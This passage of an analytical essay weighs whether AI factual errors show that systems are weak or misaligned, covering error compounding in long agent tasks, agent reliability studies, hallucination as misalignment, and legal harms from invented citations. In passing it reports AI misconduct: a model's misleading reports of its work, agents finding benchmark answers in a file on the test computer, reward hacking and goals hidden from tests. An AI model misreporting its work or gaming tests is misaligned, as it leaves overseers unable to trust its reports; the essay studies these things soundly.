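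The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, without using AI systems' factual errors as evidence. He says that nobody knows how to build a machine too capable for people to control, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He also dismisses the idea that the models will become that capable by programming better versions of themselves.

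Together, these points make a serious argument. A plan that threatened many people would probably take hundreds or thousands of steps, often in unfamiliar conditions. A system that can't keep track of who is pope will sooner or later get a step wrong, and one error may ruin the plan.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a task has n steps, each with a probability ε of going wrong. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the probability of success is

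S = (1 − ε)ⁿ

At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, applied the same calculation to the tokens of a reply, each of which has some chance of making the reply wrong.

The formula leaves out repair. A programmer who mistypes a command usually sees an error message and types it again. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, its probability of success becomes

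S = (1 − ε × (1 − r))ⁿ

If a system repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. That figure drops to about 61% if it repairs only half of its errors.

| Unrepaired errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

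Repair postpones the problem rather than removing it, since a task ten times as long needs an error rate ten times lower.

The assumption that errors are independent matters as much as the error rate. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong in 100-step tasks would finish none of them if it made exactly one error in each, but it would finish 99% of them if all its errors fell in one task out of every 100.

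An agent can repair only the errors it can find. When it writes a program, a compiler rejects invalid code and tests reveal many wrong results. When it writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker accepts or rejects every step. But when it gives a wrong birthday, such as "3 July", only an outside source can reveal the mistake. The error rate on factual questions answered without search is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors remain in finished code.

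These checks can miss errors, because tests cover only what somebody thought to test and a proof checker can't verify that the theorem is the one the user wanted. The need for such checks also partly supports the sceptics' view of what a language model can do alone. In *The illusion of Generative AI*, Marcus recommends an interview on why software verification matters more than ever now that language models write code. A model that works with a compiler and a proof checker already combines a neural network with explicit rules. But the risk depends on what the combination can do, even if the model would be unreliable without its tools.

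Some harmful tasks provide their own feedback. An intruder learns immediately whether a stolen password works, while someone trying to make a poison at home may not find out for weeks that a step went wrong. The argument that AI systems make too many simple mistakes to be dangerous is therefore less reassuring about computer intrusion than about plans that depend on slow, uncertain results in the physical world.

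### Uneven ability

A person's mistake on an easy task is strong evidence about their other abilities because human skills tend to come together. A mathematician who can prove new theorems can almost certainly count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Suppose one strong mathematician in 1,000 would miscount them, compared with one in 20 people with poor numeracy. A wrong count is then 50 times as likely from someone with poor numeracy as from a strong mathematician. But splitting words into tokens can cause strong and weak AI models alike to miscount letters. If both miscount equally often, a wrong count is not evidence about a model's mathematical ability.

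The AA-Omniscience results showed that a model's factual reliability doesn't closely follow its general ability. Jackson and colleagues compared factual reliability with scores on an index that combined ten tests, including mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but badly on factual reliability, while the older Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score on AA-Omniscience than the more capable Grok 4 Fast.

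The comparison dates from November 2025 and covers only the models available then. It also combines two properties, stored knowledge and the tendency to guess instead of declining to answer. Stored knowledge tends to increase with size, so a large gap in knowledge is some evidence of a smaller and perhaps weaker model. Guessing is much weaker evidence, because a developer can change how often a model guesses without making it better or worse at anything else.

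The gap between skills can be wide even in newer models. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, and GPT-6 Astra at most about 21%. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gives percentage scores for all three on much harder work: research-level mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4), software engineering (DeepSWE), and tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench).

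| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 74.1 | 57.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 67.4 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 52.6 |

Ability is uneven even within this table. Opus 5 is far behind Fable 5.1 in mathematics but ahead of it on DeepSWE.

If a Terminal-Bench task took 100 steps and any unrepaired error ruined it, Astra's score of 57.9% would require an effective reliability of about 99.5% per step. The real number of steps varies, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that putting a factual error rate of 20% into the formula would be very misleading. An agent that got 20% of its steps wrong and repaired none would finish a 100-step task about twice in ten billion attempts.

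OpenAI also reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. For more than a decade the best proven figure had been 246, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. A proof is a demanding test of long reasoning, because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it.

The company that sells Astra reported these scores, using each model's best result at any level of effort. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would add that success in mathematics doesn't establish general intelligence, and the table doesn't show otherwise. The tasks have well-defined goals, and much of the work is easier to check than a business plan or a medical diagnosis. Astra also failed more than 40% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

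A system can do serious damage without being generally intelligent. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the older vulnerabilities might have appeared in the training text, OpenAI made a second version from vulnerabilities reported between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, which suggests that the first test overstated its ability to attack unfamiliar software, but it was still about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%.

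Newport accepts this distinction. After AI agents under test entered real organizations' systems in 2026, he wrote that he expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carried on as they were. He blames reckless experiments rather than progress towards superintelligence, which he compares to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing. Someone can therefore agree with him that superintelligence is far off and still consider today's agents dangerous.

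### How reliable are agents?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the sceptics' argument. This Princeton study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models date from early 2024 to 2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

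Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. From the results they calculated twelve measures, which fall into four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same.
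- Robustness covers how much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data format and rewording of the task.
- Predictability covers calibration, how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and a score that combines the two.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

Outcome consistency shows how the approach differs from an accuracy score. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

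C = (2p − 1)²

An agent gets a high consistency score if it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Five successes in five attempts score 1, as do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster.

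Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that reliability has risen much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

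The separate measures improved at different rates. Most agents now handle failed tools and changed data formats well, but rewording the instructions still makes some of them fail. Calibration has improved noticeably, yet agents have not become consistently better at predicting which tasks they will fail. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for example, the agent completed 60.3% of its tasks. When the researchers paired a success with a failure, the agent had reported higher confidence in the success only 57% of the time, little better than chance. An agent like that can't use its own confidence to decide which steps to check again, which makes it much harder to repair nine errors in ten unless something outside the model detects them.

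Smaller, less capable models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task and use a different one each time.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used. Between the least and the most accurate agent on the tracker, accuracy rose by 63 percentage points and reliability by 0.16. The gap looks much smaller when we compare how far each fell short of perfect. The failure rate fell by about three quarters, from 83.3% to 20.0%, while the shortfall from perfect reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

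The reliability score also depends partly on accuracy. Its predictability component is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always claimed to be certain of success would score exactly its accuracy, so its predictability score would rise if it succeeded more often. Some of the measured rise in reliability may therefore reflect higher accuracy, which would strengthen the finding that reliability itself has improved little.

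An agent can also get a high reliability score by failing predictably. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists one agent with an accuracy of 25.7% and another with 76.2%, and both have a reliability score of 0.82. The less accurate agent would be much less useful for planning an attack or for harmless tasks. The study's findings describe how predictable the failures are, so anyone estimating what an agent can achieve also needs the accuracy figures.

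Two benchmarks are a small sample of the work agents do, and the team tried only one set of supporting software on each. The team also found that agents could sometimes get the answers to GAIA questions from a file on the test computer or from websites hosting copies of the benchmark, and it blocked both routes for the final version. It also corrected a formula in the preprint that had given a consistency score of zero to every task with mixed results. The 15 models don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the study doesn't show whether the newest agents follow the same pattern.

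The danger from an unreliable AI system also depends on how many attempts it gets. An agent that succeeds on 60% of independent attempts has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of succeeding five times in a row, which is far too low for an airline that must handle every customer correctly. The same agent has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so its unreliability would hardly hinder an attacker who needs only one success and can tolerate failures. Unreliability offers more protection where a failed attempt raises an alarm, uses up scarce materials or leads to an arrest.

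### Reliability as the last obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI could kill everyone, accept in *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) that unreliability limits what current models can do. For example, they say a model that makes things up without detecting the error can't build a moon rocket, because that takes long chains of thinking with a very low error rate.

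They don't think anyone can tell how long this limit will last. Unreliability could hold AI back for years, or it could be the last obstacle, and one clever idea could take the systems over a critical threshold. Reliable models would be very profitable and many people are working on the problem, which is a reason to expect a solution soon. But they had already been working on it for several years by 2025, which suggests that it is hard.

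A threshold could arise in long tasks because the chance of failure grows with each step. An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong will almost never complete a task of 1,000 steps. At an error rate of 0.1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.01% it succeeds 90% of the time. Even if its error rate fell steadily, the agent could fail nearly all such tasks until shortly before it became good at them.

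In *New Paper*, their own account of the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect slower progress. They estimate that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue, and doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection and expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, and so on.

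This assumption is less pessimistic than it sounds. If it also held for the error rate per step, and if developers made each tenfold reduction in the same amount of time, the length of task that an agent could complete would grow exponentially, increasing tenfold with each reduction. The sceptical conclusion therefore also requires either that each tenfold reduction takes longer than the last or that agents lack something besides reliability.

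Rabanser and colleagues suspect the second. They treat reliability as one of several barriers to AGI and expect that close study of the others, such as originality and adaptability, would reveal more areas of slow progress. Their measurements also make a single remedy look less likely, because calibration improved while the ability to pick out likely failures did not. But separate improvements could still add up to a threshold if they all came close enough together.

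Yudkowsky and Soares add that the timing matters little to their main argument, because somebody will eventually build more reliable systems, whether with language models or something else. Since this prediction has no date, today's errors can't count as evidence for or against it. Anyone deciding what to do in the next five years still needs to know how fast reliability is improving.

A useful test would give agents the same kind of work at different lengths. If 1% of steps go wrong and agents repair none of the errors, success should fall from 37% at 100 steps to 13% at 200 and 5% at 300. If they repair nine errors in ten, it should fall only from 90% to 82% and 74%. If newer agents still showed the steep decline even with compilers and tests available, the sceptics would have strong evidence that small errors limit what agents can do. Their case would also be stronger if a model's factual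 error rate predicted its failures on long tasks after testers accounted for its general ability. It would be weaker if models completed longer and longer tasks while inventing facts as often as before.

Researchers could test whether reliability is the last obstacle by improving only a model's ability to detect its own errors. A sudden rise in its success on many kinds of long tasks would suggest that little else is missing. If the model caught most of its errors but still failed because it couldn't form a workable plan or adapt when conditions changed, better reliability would not be enough.

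## Do these errors show that developers cannot control what systems learn?

Training has produced several assistants that invent birthdays, though no developer wanted this, so factual errors are evidence that developers don't fully control what their systems learn. They are weaker evidence that developers can't correct what a system has learned, because some companies have cut the errors sharply. Whether a dangerous goal in a more advanced system would be as easy to correct depends on how much it has in common with a tendency to invent dates.

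### Why an invented court case fits the training text

Yudkowsky and Soares, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, call hallucination a misalignment as well as a limitation. The misalignment they describe is a gap between what training has made the system tend to do and what users want from it.

Their example is a legal brief. In the training text, lawyers arguing that the police used too much force over a petty offence cite real cases by parties, volume, page, court and year. No lawyer writes in a brief that they don't know the case law. If a model has none of the relevant cases stored, an invented citation resembles the training text more than an admission of ignorance does. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters in small steps to make the training text more probable, therefore strengthens whatever produces confident citations.

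This pressure is strong. Suppose a model put half its probability on "I don't know the precedent" wherever a citation was due. Every real citation in the training text would become half as probable, which adds log 2, about 0.69, to the loss each time. The loss would decrease only on briefs that contain such an admission, and hardly any do.

A user can tell the model to say when it doesn't know the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares think the model may then write like a lawyer who would admit to not knowing a precedent but happens to know this one, and so never admits ignorance. DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays fit this account, since the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. But permission to say "I don't know" led GPT-5 mini to decline 71% of the questions in the I-CALM experiment, which is hard to explain if the model always writes as someone who knows the answer.

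Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that training on text prediction left the model with a disposition that nobody intended. They don't claim that the model wants to sound like a lawyer. It might have a literal motive to imitate people, sixteen motives that happen to add up to imitation, or internal machinery that nobody should call a motive. An argument that starts from hallucination therefore can't assume that the system already has a goal of its own.

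### A fault in the tests or a general problem?

Kalai and colleagues also use the word "misalignment", but they apply it to benchmarks. They argue that ordinary statistical errors persist because most tests reward guessing, and that better scoring would reduce them. They also quote the 2025 AI Index report, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". If so, the errors persisted up to 2025 partly because developers had done little to remove them.

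In both accounts, training rewarded something other than what users want, either resemblance to an expert's writing or points in an exam. Neither account depends on the model having a motive.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the gap to a particular way of scoring, which people can replace. But Yudkowsky and Soares see it as one example of a general difference between what AI systems do and what people want from them. They think this difference would have huge consequences in a smarter system. They add that training for user satisfaction has not stopped hallucination and has led assistants to flatter users, sometimes driving them into psychosis.

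Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training of this kind reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both claims can be true, since training can reduce one fault and create another. Flattery has the same form as the original problem, because a user's approval is close to, but not the same as, what developers want from an assistant.

The proposed remedy doesn't fully avoid this problem either. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect the harm it does, but they call that impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. Their scoring would be a better but still imperfect substitute for what users want. The imperfection matters little for questions about birthdays, but it could matter more for a system that is very good at finding ways to score well without doing what the score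 is meant to reward.

### From invented facts to dangerous goals

If hallucination is a warning sign of dangerous goals, the two should have a common cause. Hallucination should also persist when developers try to correct it and increase as systems become more capable.

Wrong answers and any unwanted goals have a common cause in a loose sense, since both come from training. Developers choose the data and the rewards, and training finds parameters that do well on them. But the same process also produces good translations and correct proofs, so we can't use it to predict which unwanted tendencies to expect. More specific explanations of hallucination have less to do with goals. Many wrong birthdays start with a fact missing from the training text, and there is no obvious equivalent in how a system might acquire a goal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a familiar name suppressed the features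 for declining to answer. That mechanism affects whether the model answers a question, not what its goals are.

The tendency to guess is a better candidate for evidence that developers cannot control what systems learn. Rewarding correct answers encourages guessing, much as rewarding finished work may have encouraged GPT-6.1 Astra's misleading reports.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the wider connection but don't test it. Researchers could test it by training a model to decline questions when it lacks the fact, changing nothing else in its training, and then checking how often it misreports its work or exceeds its authorization. A common cause would be more likely if the model's conduct improved along with its factual answers, and less likely if only the answers improved.

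The evidence on the persistence of these errors mostly favours Kalai and colleagues. For example, Google almost halved the share of wrong answers between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a loss of about one point of accuracy on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. By November 2026, two Gemini 4 models had hallucination rates of 4% and 11%.

Memorized questions probably don't explain such low rates. When Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions across 86 models, the average net scores differed by only 0.2 points. The gap could be larger for some models, though, and a company could train a model to be cautious on questions of this type without making it equally cautious in ordinary conversation.

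Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest rate at 4%, answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly. If the two models have similar stored knowledge, Argon withholds many answers that it could have given correctly. But Argon may have fewer facts stored, in which case its caution may have lost it few correct answers. The published figures don't show which is true. The same uncertainty applies to the comparison between Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, which was more accurate but guessed far more often.

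Corrections can also be temporary. The hallucination rate of Anthropic's models on the first version of AA-Omniscience rose from 36% with Opus 4.7 to 73% with Fable 5.1. The company may have accepted more guessing in exchange for more correct answers, or it may have failed to preserve the earlier model's caution. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning a model on new information first reduced its hallucinations and later increased them.

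Even if developers corrected factual errors permanently, that would be limited evidence that they can control a system's goals. AA-Omniscience has an answer key, so developers can count the wrong answers and see whether a change in training reduces them. They have no such key for a goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations, or that a system hides during tests. The success with factual questions shows that developers can change a tendency they can measure.

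More capable models have not consistently guessed more. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two scored within four points of each other on Artificial Analysis' index of overall intelligence, but GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 86% and GLM-5.2's was 28%. Gemini 4 Carbon later ranked first on both the newest version of that index and AA-Omniscience, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). It scored ten points higher than Fable 5.1 on the intelligence index, and its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 69% for Fable 5.1.

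These figures are evidence against the idea that more capable systems inevitably invent more facts. Yudkowsky and Soares make a different claim, that a gap which looks small now would do far more damage in a smarter system. A falling hallucination rate doesn't test that claim, because it measures how often the model guesses, not how much harm another kind of gap could do.

### Consistent bias and random variation

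*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked more directly at how failures change with capability. It asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal.

The researchers gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around their average. The study's main measure, which it calls error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

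error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is right. A model that always picks B has an error-incoherence of 0, because it makes the same mistake every time. If it picks each option half the time, its error-incoherence is 0.5 when calculated with squared errors. If it picks A 99 times in 100, the figure is 0.99. A model that is almost always right can therefore score very high on this measure.

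Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the measure, but squared errors gave similar patterns.

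The clearest result was that variance accounted for a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions tend to require longer reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts still had more variance, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Raising the models' reasoning budgets, by contrast, slightly reduced variance's share of the error in most cases.

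The results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the algorithm's target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

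Hägele and colleagues infer from this that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI persistently pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They would therefore put relatively more effort into research on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

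### Criticisms of the study

RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the share of a model's error that comes from variance can't show how dangerous the model is. A model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would count as extremely incoherent, though it would almost always do what it aimed to do. A rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also reads the results on model size differently from the paper, because coherence stayed level or rose with size in most of the experiments. Among Gemma 3 models, for example, the share of error from variance fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions.

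RobertM also objects that the small transformers' bias came from a lack of skill, whereas the worry about misalignment is that a skilled system will pursue the wrong thing. On this view, progress on the first problem provides little evidence about the second.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that he expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He also thought people would be in a much better position with a system that had as little bias as the one in RobertM's example. That seems right if the bias measures distance from what people actually want, but it is less comforting if the distance is from a flawed training target.

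In a reply, the study's team accepted some of the criticism, conceding that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The study had measured only whether errors were consistent from one attempt to the next. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", which the later text narrows to "error-incoherence".

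The finding that longer reasoning leads to more varied answers may come from the multiple-choice questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can make only a few of the options look plausible, while a long one can support more of them. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that a single number combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

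Hägele and colleagues name a further limit themselves. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias from the training objective + bias from the intended objective

In their notation, the first part is how far the model's average behaviour departs from what training rewarded, and the second is how far that reward departs from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. Where developers reward the wrong thing, they worry that the second part would make up most of the error as models improve and the other errors shrink. If Kalai and colleagues are right about exam scoring, developers are rewarding the wrong thing on factual questions.

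### Which kind of error is a wrong birthday?

DeepSeek-V3's three dates look like random variation, but a missing fact also produces bias. If a model spread its guesses evenly over all 365 dates, exactly half of its squared error would be variance. The other half would be bias, because the average of its guesses wouldn't favour the right date.

Outdated facts are closer to pure bias. The old asylum support rate that TRT Haber reported from Gemini and Claude is the same wrong figure each time. The year of England's last football trophy was a mixed case, because several models alternated between 2025 and 2022. An outdated figure involves no goal, so a consistent error is not in itself a sign of the kind of misalignment that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

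Leading models are also inconsistent on tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) grouped 544 simple prompts into families of four related ones. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts and never failed a whole family, but on average they got all four prompts right in only 85.8% of families. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, that figure would be 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%. If the failures had all fallen in the same few families, it would be close to 97%. The errors were therefore scattered across families. However, 73% of the wrong answers across all the models tested involved visual perception, so these results are only a rough guide to factual questions.

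The picture changes if we look at the decision to answer instead of the answer itself. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time, but it gave a date all three times. Count a guess as 1 and a refusal as 0, and suppose that a model should decline but guesses with probability p. Then

bias² = p²

variance = p × (1 − p)

and variance makes up 1 − p of the error. For GPT-5.5, with its hallucination rate of 86%, that would be 14%, if the model was equally likely to guess on every question it missed. Its guessing was thus mostly consistent, even if the guesses themselves varied. For Gemini 4 Carbon the same calculation gives 89%, simply because it guesses so rarely, which illustrates RobertM's complaint about the measure.

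This distinction affects which remedies can work. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several o4-mini answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Averaging can therefore help when a model usually answers a question correctly. It doesn't help when the model guesses every time, and the developer would then have to change what training rewards.

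## What harm can wrong answers do without any bad intent?

A wrong answer does harm when someone acts on it before anyone catches the mistake. Lawyers, litigants and judges have relied on invented court cases, and German courts have ordered Google to stop showing false claims about real people and companies. But in a randomized study in the UK, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. The harm future systems do by mistake will depend on how often people check them and how much people let agents do alone.

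The expected harm from one kind of question is roughly

harm = N × e × (1 − c) × h

where N is the number of answers people would act on, e is the share that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers that someone catches in time, and h is the average damage from each one that slips through. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about filing deadlines, gets 5% of them wrong, and users catch four in five of the mistakes. Ten people then rely on a wrong date. Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience measure only e, and for a different mix of questions.

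### Invented cases in court

The best-documented examples come from court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

At the end of December 2025 the database had 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 in early May 2026. The legal software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. The count tripled in less than ten months, but it grew at about the same pace before and after May, by roughly five cases a day. Charlotin adds older decisions when he finds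 them, and nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so these totals can't be turned into an error rate.

A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, yet invented citations still reach the courts. Of the 50 latest decisions listed in early May, 18 concerned lawyers, who have a professional duty to check, and 28 concerned people representing themselves, who may not know how to. The largest financial penalty among the 50 was $17,200, in Alabama.

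Some of these errors got past the people meant to catch them and were used to support binding decisions. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI in a Georgia case decided on 5 May 2026, with two invented cases and two misrepresented ones. The state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

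Specialist software has not removed the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article finding that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Three of the April 2026 cases in the database list such a product, CoCounsel or one from LexisNexis, as the source of the error.

Publicity has not solved the problem either. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that the first famous case would teach lawyers and other professionals to check AI answers. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive.

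Courts are also unusually good at finding such errors. The other side has a reason to look up every citation, and judges write down what went wrong. No opponent reads a business report or a travel plan, so a larger share of the errors in those probably goes unnoticed. The database is therefore weak evidence that lawyers are more careless than other users.

### False claims about real people

A wrong answer can harm someone who has never used the assistant. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a German doctor who learned of such an answer from a colleague in late August 2026. When someone searched for the doctor's name together with the word for "suspension", Google's AI Mode, which writes its own answers to searches, attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases to him. All of them concerned another former professor.

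The doctor complained to Google the same day. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter in mid-September did not change its position. On 24 September, the Regional Court of Aachen ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of the answer, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. The court issued the order without hearing Google first, and Google can still challenge it.

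Each fact in the answer may have been true of someone, so to find the mistake, a reader would have had to check whom the events had happened to, not just whether they had happened. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* reports that the linked news articles never named the doctor, but a prospective employer would have needed a reason to open them.

The Aachen court relied on a ruling about AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court Munich I granted an interim injunction to two publishers whom the summaries had falsely linked to subscription scams. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno explains the court's reasoning. German law usually makes a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious infringement. The Munich judges held that an overview is different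 because it combines its sources into a new text with claims found in none of them. They therefore treated the text as Google's own and held the company directly liable.

Google had argued that users could check the linked sources. The judges rejected this because the overview read as a complete answer and gave no visible warning that it might be unreliable. They also saw less need to protect overviews than ordinary search, since people can navigate the web with links alone.

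Google disagreed with the ruling and announced an appeal. A spokesman told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). But the parties settled before any higher court ruled and have not disclosed the terms.

Other German courts have treated AI overviews differently. In September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg also attributed an overview to Google, in a case where the overview contained made-up customer complaints about a company. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), however, the court required Google to act only once the company had shown that the claim was false, rather than holding it liable for every error. In early June 2026, a Berlin court treated overviews as merely a new format for search results. The Berlin and Munich outcomes are compatible, even though the courts describe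 the product differently, because the Berlin case was a trademark dispute in which the overview had accurately repeated what other websites said. A related case from Hamm, under unfair-competition law, may still reach Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

These rulings also affect companies' incentives. If users bear all the harm from errors, a company gains little from preventing them. A duty to correct errors after a complaint gives it a reason to answer complaints, while direct liability also gives it a reason to prevent the errors. The Hamburg approach offers little protection to someone who never learns what strangers see when they search for his name. The doctor found out only because a colleague told him.

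### When everyone gets the same answer

Suppose a million people ask about a voter registration deadline, and each adviser has a 2% chance of being wrong. If they all ask different advisers who err independently, about 20,000 people get a wrong date. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 98% chance that nobody gets a wrong date and a 2% chance that all million do. The expected number of people misled is 20,000 either way, but relying on one model makes it far more likely that everyone is misled at once.

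Shared errors are also harder for users to notice, because two friends who compare answers from the same assistant will see the same mistake. This danger is greatest for outdated facts and common misconceptions, which a model tends to repeat. But a company that knows about a shared error can correct it for everybody at once.

AI answers to different questions can also draw on the same few sources. In July 2026, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch ran almost 4,500 searches about three German state elections through a Google interface for researchers. Nearly half of the links in the AI Overviews led to fewer than ten sources, the German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*. Those sources included public broadcasters, Wikipedia and YouTube. An error in one of them could spread to many answers, though this finding doesn't show that the overviews were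 wrong.

### Do people end up believing false things?

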